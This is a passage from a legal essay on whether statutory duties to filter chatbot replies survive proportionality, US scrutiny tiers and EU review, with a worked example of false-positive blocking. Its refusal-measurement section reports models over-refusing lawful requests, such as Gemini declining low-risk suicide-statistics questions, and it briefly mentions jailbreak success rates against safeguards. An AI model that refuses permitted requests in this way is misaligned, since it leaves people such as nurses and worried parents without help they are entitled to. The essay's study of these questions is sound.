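|---|---|---|---|
| Light (1) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Moderate (2) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Serious (4) | 1 | 2 | 4 |

If a court considers a duty to show a crisis-line number a light interference, it will uphold the duty even on the weakest evidence. For a total ban on chatbots, if that is a serious interference, the state needs certainty just to reach a stalemate. Certainty is hard to achieve because the state has to show both that the measure stops particular answers and that those answers cause harm. For example, a filter might block 98 percent of replies that encourage self-harm, but researchers might still disagree about whether such replies lead anyone to self-harm.

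Uncertainty about the interference, by contrast, helps the government, because the reliability of the evidence for the interference is part of the numerator. Suppose the government never measured over-blocking, so a court considers it only plausible that the filter interferes moderately with lawful expression. The numerator falls from 2 to 1. If prevention is also only plausible, the denominator is 2 and the result is 0.5 instead of 1, so the government has improved its case by not testing its filter. A court can prevent this by keeping the burden of proof on the state and assuming the interference is real until the state shows otherwise.

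The most common objection to the formula is that its numbers only make a judgment look like a calculation. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that judges have no rational standard for weighing principles, and so do it arbitrarily or by habit. For example, a judge who dislikes a filter can call the interference serious, score it as a 4 and present the result as arithmetic.

Alexy replies with the example of tobacco. Requiring health warnings on cigarette packets interferes lightly with manufacturers' freedom to do business, while banning tobacco would interfere seriously. The health risks of smoking are serious. Hardly anyone would reverse those ratings, and anyone who did would have to give reasons that others could examine. Alexy concludes that judgments of seriousness can be rational even though nobody can measure seriousness with an instrument.

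This answers Habermas in easy cases but helps less when reasonable people disagree about the rating, such as whether a filter that blocks 10 of every 100 harmless replies interferes lightly or moderately. The choice of scale can also decide a case. If Alexy scored seriousness as 1, 2 and 3 instead of 1, 2 and 4, the moderate filter with plausible evidence would score 2 divided by 1.5, or about 1.33, and the law would fail instead of reaching a stalemate. Alexy doubles the scores because he thinks interference with a right gets harder and harder to justify as it becomes more serious. That reasoning supports a scale with widening gaps, but not these exact numbers. A judge would therefore have to explain in words why the legislature may, or may not, act on evidence that is plausible but unproven.

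## How do the US scrutiny tiers work, and how do they differ from proportionality?

Judges who follow Alexy demand better evidence from the state as the interference with a right becomes more serious. American judges set that demand earlier, by deciding what kind of law they are reviewing, which places it in one of three tiers of scrutiny. They strike down nearly every law in the strictest tier and uphold nearly every law in the most lenient, so the two sides argue hard about which tier applies.

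### How a court chooses the tier

The most important distinction is between content-based and content-neutral laws. The leading case, *Reed v. Town of Gilbert*, concerned an Arizona town that regulated outdoor signs according to the type of information on them. An ideological sign could cover 20 square feet and stay up indefinitely, but a church without its own building could put up only six-square-foot signs directing people to its Sunday services and had to remove them within an hour of the service. The Supreme Court (2015) held that the code was content-based because it singled out particular subjects, even though it favored no viewpoint on them. Justice Clarence Thomas defined a law as content-based if it applies to speech "because of the topic discussed or the idea or message expressed", as quoted in the New York Times.

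A law that required chatbots to refuse questions about suicide would be content-based under this definition, even if the legislature had good motives. A law that ended every chatbot session after an hour probably would not be, unless it exempted some subjects. In 2022 the Court narrowed the definition slightly. Austin, Texas, had stricter rules for signs advertising something elsewhere than for signs advertising something on the same property. The Court held that this distinction was content-neutral, even though an inspector has to read a sign to apply it.

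Some laws regulate conduct and burden speech only incidentally. David O'Brien burned his draft card in 1966 to protest the Vietnam War. The Court upheld his conviction under what became intermediate scrutiny, because the government had reasons for preserving draft cards that had nothing to do with his message. If a law has no particular effect on speech, the First Amendment usually doesn't apply. A fire code for data centers might raise the cost of every answer a model generates, but a court probably wouldn't review it as a restriction on speech.

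Courts review restrictions on advertising under a separate test that resembles intermediate scrutiny. Since 1980, a state that restricts truthful advertising for a lawful product has had to show that the restriction directly advances a substantial interest and fits that interest reasonably well. An advertisement for a chatbot is commercial speech, but the chatbot's answers generally are not, even if the user pays for them, just as selling a novel does not make it commercial speech. Duties to disclose facts about a product follow separate and sometimes milder rules.

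Finally, some kinds of speech have historically had no First Amendment protection, including obscenity, defamation, fraud and incitement. A law that restricts only such speech gets the most lenient review.

### What each tier requires

In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), a case about age checks on pornographic websites, the Supreme Court majority restated the three tests. The table adds who has to prove what.

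| Tier | Typical law | Test | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | Restricts only unprotected speech, or no speech | Some conceivable set of facts would make the law a rational way to pursue a legitimate aim | The challenger must rule out every conceivable justification |
| Intermediate | Content-neutral, or burdens speech incidentally | The law advances an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary | The state |
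| Strict | Restricts protected speech because of its content | The law is the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling interest | The state |

Under rational basis review the state needs no evidence at all, and a judge may even supply a justification that the legislature never considered.

Under intermediate scrutiny, the state has some freedom to choose between measures, but it can't ignore the milder ones. In 2014 the Court struck down a Massachusetts law that kept people 35 feet from the entrances of abortion clinics. The state had not shown that it had seriously tried to deal with obstruction in ways that left people free to talk to patients on the sidewalk.

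Laws rarely survive strict scrutiny in speech cases. The *Paxton* majority counted only one clear example in the Supreme Court, a 2010 ruling that upheld a ban on giving material support to foreign terrorist organizations, and in that case the justices deferred to the executive on national security. Thomas wrote that strict scrutiny works only if it is "fatal in fact" in all but truly extraordinary circumstances. Justice Elena Kagan, who dissented, called it highly rigorous but not fatal.

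### Evidence of harm

The Supreme Court's *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) shows how much evidence strict scrutiny can require. California had banned the sale and rental of violent video games to minors. The Court held that the First Amendment protects video games as it protects books and films, and refused to add violent speech directed at children to the categories of unprotected speech.

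California conceded that it could not show that the games directly caused harm to minors. Its studies showed at best a correlation with tiny effects, such as children making louder noises in the few minutes after playing. Other violent media had much the same effects, and California had not restricted them. The state argued that its legislature could make a prediction when psychologists disagreed. Justice Antonin Scalia answered that the state "bears the risk of uncertainty", so ambiguous proof was not enough.

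Calvert and Bunker (2013) write in *An Actual Problem in First Amendment Jurisprudence* that the Court had never before used the phrase "direct causal link" in a free speech case. The phrase sets a much higher standard than the "reasoned apprehension of harm" that Canada's Supreme Court accepted in *Bryan*. A legislature that wanted to stop chatbots from discussing self-harm with teenagers could probably meet the Canadian standard today, but the American standard might require studies that nobody can ethically carry out.

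California also could not justify its law by small gains in effectiveness. The games industry already had voluntary age ratings, which many shops enforced. Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, pointed out that 20 percent of those under 17 could still buy games rated for mature players. Scalia replied that a state has no compelling interest in "each marginal percentage point by which its goals are advanced".

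### Less restrictive alternatives

In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), the federal government lost because of a less restrictive alternative. Congress had made it a crime to post commercial material "harmful to minors" online, with a defense for websites that checked visitors' ages. The challengers proposed that the government instead encourage parents to install filtering software, which would let adults read what they liked without identifying themselves.

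The Court held, by five votes to four, that the government had probably failed to show that the software would be less effective than the law. A commission created by Congress had rated such software more effective than age checks, and the software could block foreign websites that American prosecutors could not reach. The law never took effect.

Breyer objected in dissent that parents could already buy the software, and children were still finding pornography. He added that it is "always less restrictive to do nothing than to do something". The majority partly answered him by saying that Congress could do more to promote the software than it had done. But Breyer identified a real weakness in this kind of reasoning, which is that a court can nearly always imagine a voluntary measure that would work well if everyone adopted it.

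### Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton

In 2023, Texas revived the idea of mandatory age checks with a law covering commercial websites where more than a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors. Visitors must prove they are adults with government identification or transactional data, such as job or mortgage records. Children have no constitutional right to see this material, but adults have a right to see much of it.

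Three courts each applied a different tier to the law. The trial court applied strict scrutiny and suspended the law. The appeals court applied rational basis review and lifted the suspension. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the law 6–3 under intermediate scrutiny.

Thomas reasoned that states may keep children from material that is obscene for them, and may use ordinary means to do so, such as the age checks long required of shops that sell pornographic magazines. He concluded that adults have no right to see such material without proving their age, so any burden on them was only incidental, as in O'Brien's case. FIRE's *Supreme Court case upholding age-verification for online adult content* criticizes the resulting idea of "partially protected speech" as new.

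Kagan thought this reasoning circular. The Texas law identifies speech by its content and burdens adults who want to see it, which she regarded as a plain case for strict scrutiny. In her view, the majority avoided that result by defining adults' right to see the speech as already subject to that burden. She also accused the majority of choosing the test that would produce its preferred outcome. Thomas had indeed argued that strict scrutiny would endanger even age checks in shops, which nobody had thought to challenge. That practical concern is serious, but it does not explain why the Texas law was content-neutral toward adults.

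The lower tier mattered because the challengers again proposed filtering software as an alternative to age checks. Thomas was willing to assume that filtering would work at least as well, but held that this made no difference because a law can pass intermediate scrutiny without being the least restrictive option. The same alternative had led the Court to rule against a federal law in 2004, but the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) notes that the Court used a stricter test in that case.

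*Paxton* would help a state defend a law requiring age checks for chatbots that generate pornography. It gives less support to age checks for chatbots that discuss diets, drugs or suicide, because the Court has never held that such speech is unprotected for children. Thomas agreed with Kagan that courts must apply the same scrutiny to a burden on fully protected speech as to a ban on it.

### Ohio's social media law

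Most speech on social media is lawful for children as well as adults, and courts have disagreed about how to review laws that restrict children's access to social media. The federal appeals court that covers Florida applied intermediate scrutiny in November 2025, but a federal court in Virginia applied strict scrutiny in February 2026. The Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce a similar law for the time being, although Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that enforcement would likely violate the First Amendment.

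Ohio requires social media companies to get a parent's consent before a child under 16 can open an account. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, persuaded a trial court to strike down the law. The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* on June 18, 2026, but the three judges each gave different reasons. None extended *Paxton*'s intermediate scrutiny to the law.

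Judges Eric Clay and Kevin Ritz both considered the law content-based. It exempts websites where users only comment on news stories, and officials may consider a site's subject matter when deciding whether children are likely to visit it. Both judges therefore applied strict scrutiny, but Clay thought the law passed and Ritz thought it failed.

Clay distinguished *Brown* by the strength of the evidence. Ohio relied on a 2023 advisory from the US Surgeon General, which cited a study of 6,595 adolescents. Those who spent more than three hours a day on social media had double the risk of poor mental health, including symptoms of depression and anxiety. Clay found the link "neither novel nor implausible" and held that this was enough. The Supreme Court had used similar language in a 2000 campaign finance case, but it was not applying strict scrutiny. Clay's reasoning is hard to reconcile with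 Scalia's view that ambiguous proof is not enough.

Mike Masnick goes too far when he objects, in a post collected in Masnick and Gellis's *Netchoice stories*, that the Surgeon General admitted there was no causal evidence. The Surgeon General's advisory says that most of the research is correlational, but it also describes what happened as Facebook opened to one American college after another. Depression rose 9 percent over its starting level and anxiety 12 percent. Because Facebook reached the colleges at different times, researchers could separate its effect from other changes. But the researchers studied college students rather than children under 16, and an earlier version of Facebook.

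Ritz accepted that social media can harm children but doubted that the law would help, since a parent consents once and the child can then use the platform unsupervised. The state's lawyers had also told the trial court that companies would not have to check whether a child was lying about being over 16. Clay answered that the parents' involvement would itself reduce the harm. He also rejected the alternative of telling parents about existing controls, because they may not know which platforms their children use.

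Calvert (2026) criticizes the ruling in *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal* and calls it an unusual setback for NetChoice. NetChoice indicated that it would appeal, according to *Split Cincinnati court rules to reinstate Ohio law on parental consent* (So, 2026). Until a higher court intervenes, the case offers weak support for Clay's version of strict scrutiny, because no other judge on the panel joined it.

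### Challenging a whole law

The third judge, Alice Batchelder, voted for Ohio without deciding which tier applied. She thought NetChoice had not met the requirements for a facial challenge, which asks a court to strike down a whole law rather than block its application to particular conduct.

Outside free speech cases, a facial challenge normally succeeds only if a law has no constitutional applications. The standard is easier to meet in speech cases, where the law's unconstitutional applications must substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. In *Moody* (2024), the Supreme Court required judges to make this comparison by first determining everything the law covers, then deciding which applications violate the First Amendment and weighing those against the rest. The challenger must supply the evidence.

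NetChoice had agreed to skip discovery, the stage at which the parties collect evidence from each other. After *Moody*, the trial judge asked whether the evidence was still sufficient, and NetChoice said it was. Batchelder disagreed because she could not tell how many of the covered services curated a feed, which may be the company's own expression, and how many only delivered private messages.

Ritz replied that every covered platform had the same duty to exclude children without parental consent, so every application raised the same problem. His argument depends on the children's rights, and Clay and Batchelder held that NetChoice could not assert them. Its members profit from children's attention and from the contracts that Ohio wanted parents to see. Judge Conway had cited the Oklahoma beer vendor case in letting Character Technologies rely on its users' rights, and Ritz cited it too.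 An AI company that defended teenagers' access to companion chatbots would now face this conflict-of-interest objection in Ohio and the other Sixth Circuit states.

The rules on facial challenges can reverse the burden of proof in practice. France's Constitutional Council struck down a social media ban partly because it covered hobby communities that nobody had shown to be dangerous. NetChoice similarly objected that Ohio's law covered sites without the features that worried the state. Clay answered that covering some harmless sites did not make the law invalid on its face, and that NetChoice had not identified which of its members ran such sites.

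A company that challenged a broad chatbot law would therefore need evidence about tutors, help-desk bots and companion apps, including those of its competitors. Challenging the law only as applied to its own product would be easier, but a win would leave the law in force for everyone else.

### Where the balancing happens

Strict scrutiny and the Oakes test overlap considerably. Under both, the state must have an important aim and explain why it rejected milder measures. Narrow tailoring, the American term for a close fit between a law and its aim, closely resembles minimal impairment. Intermediate scrutiny is more lenient than either on this point, because the state can win even if an equally effective alternative would restrict less speech.

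Suppose again that a state requires a filter that blocks 98 of every 100 harmful replies and 10 of every 100 harmless ones, when a narrower filter would block 95 and 1. A Canadian court would ask how much blocking the three extra harmful replies matters. Under strict scrutiny, the state could argue that the narrower filter is not a real alternative because it is less effective, but Scalia's remark about marginal percentage points suggests that this argument would fail. Under intermediate scrutiny, the state would need to show only that the wider filter does not block *substantially* more harmless replies than necessary. Under rational basis review, nobody would have to measure how many replies either filter blocks.

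American courts have no separate final balancing step. The categories are supposed to make one unnecessary because they already reflect a judgment about how valuable a kind of speech is and how dangerous a kind of restriction is. A judge who puts a law in the top tier has in effect weighted the case very heavily toward the speaker before considering the harm.

In hard cases, judges find other ways to give the harm more weight. In *Paxton*, Thomas moved the law to a lower tier because he considered strict scrutiny "ill suited for such nuanced work". Clay kept Ohio's law in the top tier but asked for less evidence and described parental consent as a "marginal burden". A Canadian judge would have had to compare that burden openly with the benefit to children.

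### Should American courts adopt proportionality?

Breyer, who retired from the Court in 2022, was the leading judicial advocate of using proportionality review in the US. In *Reed*, he wanted to treat content discrimination as a "rule of thumb" rather than an "automatic strict scrutiny trigger", as MTSU's *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* reports. Many ordinary laws depend on content, including rules about drug labels and what companies tell investors. He preferred to ask whether a law harmed speech out of proportion to its aims.

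Justice Breyer had used this method in *Brown*, although he called it strict scrutiny. He thought the burden on speech was modest because parents could still buy violent video games for their children, and he considered the studies good enough for the Court to defer to California. But he did not always side with the government when he applied proportionality. In 2012 he voted to strike down a federal law against lying about military medals, partly because the government could publish a list of the real recipients.

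In *Constitutional Law in an Age of Proportionality* (2015), the constitutional scholar Vicki Jackson argues that proportionality makes judges explain their decisions better and exposes injustices that American categorical rules can hide. One of her examples is a Texas mother whom police handcuffed and jailed over a seat belt offense with a maximum fine of $50. The Supreme Court upheld the arrest because the officer had good grounds to believe she had committed it. Jackson accepts that categorical rules suit some areas of law.

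Jamal Greene argues in *Rights as Trumps?* (2018) that Americans treat rights as nearly absolute, so courts must tell one side that it has no right at all. He would have courts accept that both sides often have rights and look closely at the facts. Under this approach, Judge Conway could have treated the chatbot's replies in Garcia's suit against Character Technologies as speech and still let the case proceed because of what was at stake for a vulnerable child.

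Defenders of categories distrust judges who weigh speech against its social costs. When the government asked the Supreme Court in 2010 to use such weighing to decide whether the First Amendment covered videos of animal cruelty, Chief Justice John Roberts called the proposal "startling and dangerous". Two years earlier, in a gun case, Scalia had argued that a right gives no real guarantee if judges can decide each time whether it is worth enforcing. Judges may share the public's fears, and unpopular speakers then need a rule that leaves judges little discretion. Cameron found that most free-expression claims fail in Canada's Supreme Court, which gives this worry some support, though she could not show that weighing was the cause.

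Categories should also let people know in advance what the state can forbid. They do this well for the worst laws. If a state ordered chatbots not to criticize the governor, a chatbot company's lawyers could predict how a court would rule without commissioning a study. Categories give little guidance for laws such as those in *Paxton*, where the judges could not agree on which tier applied.

A third approach would rely on history instead of tiers or weighing. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Free Speech Coalition Brings Text, History, and Tradition* (2025) describes *Paxton* as Thomas's attempt to extend to free speech the method he used for gun laws in 2022, which requires the state to show that a law fits a historical tradition. The post expresses doubt that the attempt will work. The method would be especially hard to apply to chatbots, because judges would first have to agree on whether a generated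 reply is more like a book, a conversation or a product.

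## Would a legal duty to filter AI outputs survive review?

Canada's Bill C-34 would impose duties on social media companies and companies that run chatbots. Sections 48 to 57 list what a company must try to stop its chatbot from doing, so these duties are specific enough to test against the constitutional rules.

### The chatbot duties in Bill C-34

The bill covers AI systems open to the public in Canada if people can use them to simulate a lasting human-like relationship, such as a friendship, a romance or therapy. Companion apps clearly qualify. ChatGPT probably does too, because the definition depends on what a system can do, not how most people use it. Cabinet would set the number of users at which the duties begin, and could designate smaller services that pose a significant risk.

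Section 49 requires measures "adequate to mitigate the risk" that a chatbot will communicate harmful content to a user. The bill recognizes seven kinds:

- intimate images shared without consent, including realistic AI-generated ones
- child sexual abuse material, including material that harms survivors again
- inducements to children to harm themselves
- bullying of children
- incitement to violence
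- the stirring up of hatred
- material promoting terrorism or violent extremism

Some of the definitions are narrower than their labels. Content "induces a child to harm themselves" only if it advocates or counsels self-harm, disordered eating or suicide, and could, in context, cause a child to do it. An essay on Ophelia's death falls outside that definition, so a company that blocked every mention of suicide would be doing more than section 49 requires.

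Section 51 requires a chatbot to "immediately interrupt" a conversation if the user expresses suicidal thoughts, or an intention to self-harm or to kill or seriously injure someone. The chatbot must then direct the user to a crisis service that suits the situation, is available at that moment and lets the user talk to a human. The section does not specify when the conversation may resume. A woman who has had suicidal thoughts for years, and mentions them while asking for help with a letter to her doctor, would get the same interruption as someone in immediate danger.

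Under section 53, companies would have to reduce the risk that a chatbot poses as a human being, or that it poses as a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional and gives advice in that role that users could reasonably be expected to rely on. They would also have to curb manipulative techniques that build emotional attachment in a way that may lead users to withdraw from other people or lose touch with reality. The section also covers encouraging self-harm, suicide or serious violence, and regulations could add other behaviors.

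### Protection for lawful replies

Under section 32(3), the bill's main duty on social media companies does not require measures that "unreasonably or disproportionately limit users' expression", but sections 48 to 57 contain no such limit for chatbots. Section 32 also lists what the new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, must consider when it decides whether a platform's measures are adequate, including the company's technical and financial capacity, while section 49 has no such list. In *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem*, the Substack writer arcanistzed asks for clearer criteria in sections 49 and 53.

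A court could partly fill the gap by interpretation. The bill's stated purposes include letting people benefit from chatbots and respecting freedom of expression, so a judge might conclude that a filter that blocks too much is not "adequate". But when a legislature protects something in one section and omits it from a parallel section, judges often assume the omission was deliberate. Parliament could remove the doubt by copying one sentence from section 32 into section 49.

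The reporting rules have a similar gap. Users could flag harmful replies, but the bill gives them no tool for flagging wrongful refusals. Each company must assess how well its measures reduce the listed risks, but need not count the harmless replies it blocks unless later regulations require this. The drafters did consider errors elsewhere, since the regulator must account for incorrect labels when it reviews how platforms label AI-generated content.

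The penalties also encourage companies to block outputs. A violation could cost a company up to C$10 million or 3 percent of its global revenue, whichever is greater, and each day counts as a separate violation. Defying a Commission order could bring a fine of up to C$20 million or 5 percent. A company that took all due care has a defense, but sections 48 to 57 set no penalty for refusing too often. The Los Angeles bookseller in *Smith v. California* faced a similar choice between narrowing his stock and risking punishment.

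### Critics, defenders and the committee

The Justice Centre (2026) supports the goal of protecting children but argues that the vague chatbot duties will encourage over-censorship. Schuler, in *OpenMedia to CHPC*, reports that the digital rights group OpenMedia asked the parliamentary committee to build rights protection into companies' safety plans. Geist (2026), in *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, supports the idea of a legal duty to act responsibly but counts 50 key decisions that the bill defers, 19 to cabinet and 31 to a Commission that does not yet exist.

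Defenders reply that voluntary measures have failed. The culture minister, Marc Miller, told the committee that online hate leads people to suicide, self-harm and violence, and mentioned the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Another witness said that twenty years of self-regulation by big technology companies had failed (howardalaw, 2026, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*). Griffin (2026) reported in *‘Waiting too long’* that some young people want a stronger bill. Defenders could also answer Geist that detailed rules about chatbots would soon be out of date, though this doesn't explain why the Act itself leaves out a basic protection for lawful speech.

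On December 5, 2026, the committee had one day of public testimony left and planned to turn to amendments in the new year. The government has a majority, so Miller can largely decide which amendments pass. The one he has suggested would extend the bill to gaming platforms, according to Collins (2026) in *Miller considering amending C-34 to include video game platforms*.

### California's SB 243

California has a narrower filter duty. Under SB 243, a company may not let a companion chatbot talk with users unless the company maintains a protocol for preventing "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content". Under the protocol, the company must refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service, and it must publish details of the protocol. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images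 or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction and for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

SB 243 exempts customer-service bots and video-game characters that talk only about the game, which answers part of the objection that France's Constitutional Council made to the ban on social media. But its phrase "suicide content" is broader than anything in Bill C-34. Read literally, it covers the essay on Ophelia as well as encouragement to die. A California court could avoid that result by reading the phrase narrowly in light of the law's aim.

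The court orders on Minnesota's nudification law give no guidance on the First Amendment, so a prediction about SB 243 has to rest mainly on cases about other kinds of speech.

### How often do filters block lawful requests?

How often models refuse lawful requests depends heavily on the subject and on how researchers choose the requests. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues found that most leading models rarely refused lawful but controversial prompts outright. *OR-Bench* (Cui and colleagues, 2025) used a harder test of 80,000 harmless prompts designed to sound dangerous. Models that refused more harmful requests generally also refused more of these harmless ones.

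Companies can also measure refusals in ordinary use. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that Anthropic built mainly to block help with chemical and biological weapons. An earlier version had refused far too many harmless requests. The newer version cut the success rate of simulated attempts to defeat the model's safeguards from 86 percent to 4.4 percent, and raised refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reported that a successor refused 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic.

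These low rates show that a filter can be precise when its target is narrow. Few people ask about making nerve agents, and their questions look different from most others. Whether a reply bullies a child or stirs up hatred depends much more on context.

Questions about suicide are also difficult to filter accurately. McBain and colleagues (2025) had clinicians rate how risky it would be to answer 30 such questions directly, then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times. None of the three directly answered the questions with the highest risk, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered those with the lowest. But the chatbots did not meaningfully distinguish between the levels in the middle, where a court would most want a filter to be accurate. Gemini often declined even low-risk questions, such as requests for statistics.

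Users can also evade filters, so none will catch every harmful request.

### A worked example

When harmful requests are rare, even an accurate filter can block more lawful requests than harmful ones. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. A filter that catches 95 percent of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5 percent of the others would block 950 harmful requests and 4,995 lawful ones.

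| | Harmful requests | Lawful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 950 | 4,995 |
| Answered | 50 | 994,005 |

The filter blocks 5,945 requests, 4,995 of them (84 percent) in error. A challenger would emphasize that figure. The government would point out that the filter lets through 99.5 percent of lawful requests.

Both figures are correct, but neither is enough to decide whether the duty meets the minimal impairment test. The 84 percent depends on how rare harmful requests are. If 10,000 of the million requests were harmful, the same filter would make about as many mistakes, but they would make up only 34 percent of its blocks. The 99.5 percent doesn't show whose requests are wrongly refused. If 10,000 of the lawful requests were about suicide and all the mistakes fell among them, the filter would refuse half of the lawful requests on that subject, including some from nurses, novelists and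 worried parents.

The figures also don't measure how much each refusal matters. A novelist who can rephrase the question or look in a library loses little time, but a parent who asks at night what to do about a child's messages may have no one else to ask at that hour. Similarly, one of the 950 harmful requests might have led to a death, while many of the others would have caused no harm.

Minimal impairment requires a comparison with another measure. Suppose a narrower filter catches 93 percent of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.1 percent of the lawful ones, stopping 930 harmful requests and 999 lawful ones. The wider filter stops 20 more harmful requests but wrongly refuses 3,996 more lawful ones, or about 200 for each additional harmful request stopped. A judge can ask the government whether stopping those 20 justifies the additional wrongful refusals, which is far more useful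 than asking whether 84 percent sounds like a high share of refusals to be wrongful.

Another alternative could be to have the chatbot itself give a crisis-line number and then answer, or explain a subject in general terms without the dangerous details. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that training its models to give such partial answers instead of flat refusals made them safer and more helpful. If that holds for questions about suicide, a legal duty to refuse outright would be harder to defend.

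### The EU ruling on upload filters

The EU's Court of Justice ruled on a filtering requirement in *Poland v. Parliament and Council* (2022). A 2019 copyright directive held large platforms such as YouTube liable for infringing uploads unless they made "best efforts" to block works that copyright owners had identified. Poland argued that the rule forced platforms to check every upload with automated tools and so violated freedom of expression.

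The Court agreed that large platforms had no practical alternative to automated filters, and that the duty therefore limited the right in Article 11 of the EU Charter. It still upheld the duty because the directive contained enough safeguards. Platforms may not block lawful uploads, and users may quote, criticize and parody other people's works. Copyright owners must first supply information that identifies their works. Users can complain about a block, and a human must review the complaint.

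The Court added that a filter that might not adequately distinguish unlawful from lawful content would be incompatible with Article 11, but it set no maximum error rate. Henrik Saugmandsgaard Øe, the advocate general who advised the Court, had argued that platforms should not use a filter if current technology could not avoid a significant rate of wrongful blocks.

Under the ruling, a duty to filter chatbot replies is more likely to survive if it is narrow and includes a remedy for mistakes. A copyright filter compares an upload with a reference file. A filter for harmful replies has no such file and must assess what a sentence means to a particular user, so it will be less reliable at distinguishing lawful from unlawful content. The Court also held that platforms cannot be required to block uploads if they would have to assess the content independently to establish that it is unlawful. But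 that limit rested on the directive's ban on general monitoring and was meant to protect other people's uploads, so a company checking its own chatbot's replies has a weaker claim to it.

The complaint procedure would also need adapting, because someone using an AI may need an answer that night, while a YouTube user can wait a few days for a video to be restored. A useful safeguard would let an adult challenge a refusal immediately, perhaps by explaining why they asked, and would require the company to publish how often its reviewers reverse the filter's decisions.

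### One filter duty under the three tests

Suppose a legislature requires every large chatbot to block replies that encourage suicide or explain how to carry it out. The statute defines both terms, a regulator approves each filter, and the approved filters perform like the one in the worked example.

A Canadian court would probably be quick to find that the duty limits section 2(b). The statute prescribes the limit, and preventing suicide is a pressing objective. Canada already makes it a crime to counsel a person to die by suicide. The rational connection is also easy to show, since it is reasonable to suppose that fewer such replies will mean fewer deaths, even if some users evade the filter.

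Minimal impairment would decide the case. The government would have to explain why it rejected the narrower filter and the partial answers, and 20 extra blocks in a million requests might not justify that choice if the refusals disproportionately affect people seeking help. Its case would be stronger if it had tested several filters and given users a way to contest refusals. At final balancing, a court would probably uphold a well-tested filter, because most refusals do users little harm and the filter is meant to prevent deaths. Bill C-34 would be harder to defend on this point than the imagined statute, since it does not require anyone to measure the refusals.

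The European Court of Human Rights would first ask whether companies and users could foresee what the law forbids. The statutory definitions help here, and the law aims to protect health. The Court would leave the state more room than in a case about political speech, because the replies are mostly private advice. Under *Animal Defenders*, it would then consider how carefully parliament had examined the rule, including its effect on lawful questions. If the filter duty came from EU legislation, the Court of Justice of the EU would ask whether the filter distinguished lawful from unlawful replies well enough and whether users had a remedy. In both courts, the result would again depend mainly on necessity.

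An American court would first have to decide whether chatbot replies are speech, which Judge Conway left open. If they are not, the law needs only a rational basis and survives. If they are, the law is content-based and faces strict scrutiny unless it reaches only unprotected speech.

In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), the Minnesota Supreme Court considered the case of William Melchert-Dinkel, a nurse who had posed online as a suicidal young woman and urged people to kill themselves. The court struck down the parts of a state law that banned "encouraging" and "advising" suicide, because they also covered general discussion of the subject. It upheld the ban on "assisting", which can include giving a particular person instructions. A filter duty limited to instructions for someone who has expressed an intention to die would therefore have a fair chance of surviving review. A duty to filter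 encouragement would probably fail, particularly if the court followed *Brown* and demanded proof that such replies cause deaths. The state could cite individual deaths like Sewell Setzer's, but it would have to explain why crisis referrals and partial answers would not be enough.

The same filter could therefore be lawful in Toronto and Strasbourg and partly unlawful in Minneapolis, even if every judge accepted the same evidence about how it performs.

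### Advice from chatbots

States have long required licenses for people who give medical, legal or psychological advice, but the US Supreme Court's March 2026 decision in *Chiles v. Salazar* made it harder for legislatures to defend rules on chatbot advice as regulation of a profession. The case concerned a Colorado law that barred licensed counselors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counselor who only talks with her clients, argued that the law restricted her speech. The lower courts had treated the law as a regulation of professional conduct and applied rational basis review.

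The Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for Chiles. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the law, as applied to talk therapy, regulated speech based on viewpoint, because it let counselors support a client's gender transition but not help a client resist one. The Court sent the case back for more rigorous review. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, stressing the states' traditional power to regulate medical treatment.

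If a licensed counselor's words to a patient are speech, a state can hardly argue that a chatbot's words lose protection just because they resemble treatment. It could still argue that they are not speech because no person speaks them. The ruling also creates a problem for laws on self-harm, because a law that forbids a chatbot to encourage suicide but lets it discourage suicide favors one viewpoint, however sensible that preference is. To defend such a law, a state would have to show that it restricts unprotected speech or passes strict scrutiny.

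Rules that do not favor a viewpoint may be more likely to survive review. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, agreed with the result in *Chiles* but noted that a content-based but viewpoint-neutral law would be a harder case. Illinois has had such a law since August 2025. It bars companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, whatever the chatbot advises. The state can argue that it is protecting patients from unqualified therapists. A challenger could respond that the law also denies willing adults a conversation that many cannot afford to have with a human therapist, and that requiring a clear warning would be less restrictive.

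Bill C-34's rule on posing as a professional is much easier to defend than the Illinois ban, because it targets a lie. A chatbot may explain the side effects of a medicine, but it may not claim to be a doctor while doing so. A filter can recognize a false claim to hold a license more reliably than it can recognize bad advice, and blocking that claim doesn't deprive users of any true information. The rule also requires that someone could reasonably rely on the advice, so a chatbot that plays a surgeon in a story is probably allowed. Even in the United States, where the Supreme Court has protected some lies, states may punish fraud.

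### Demands about a model's political viewpoint

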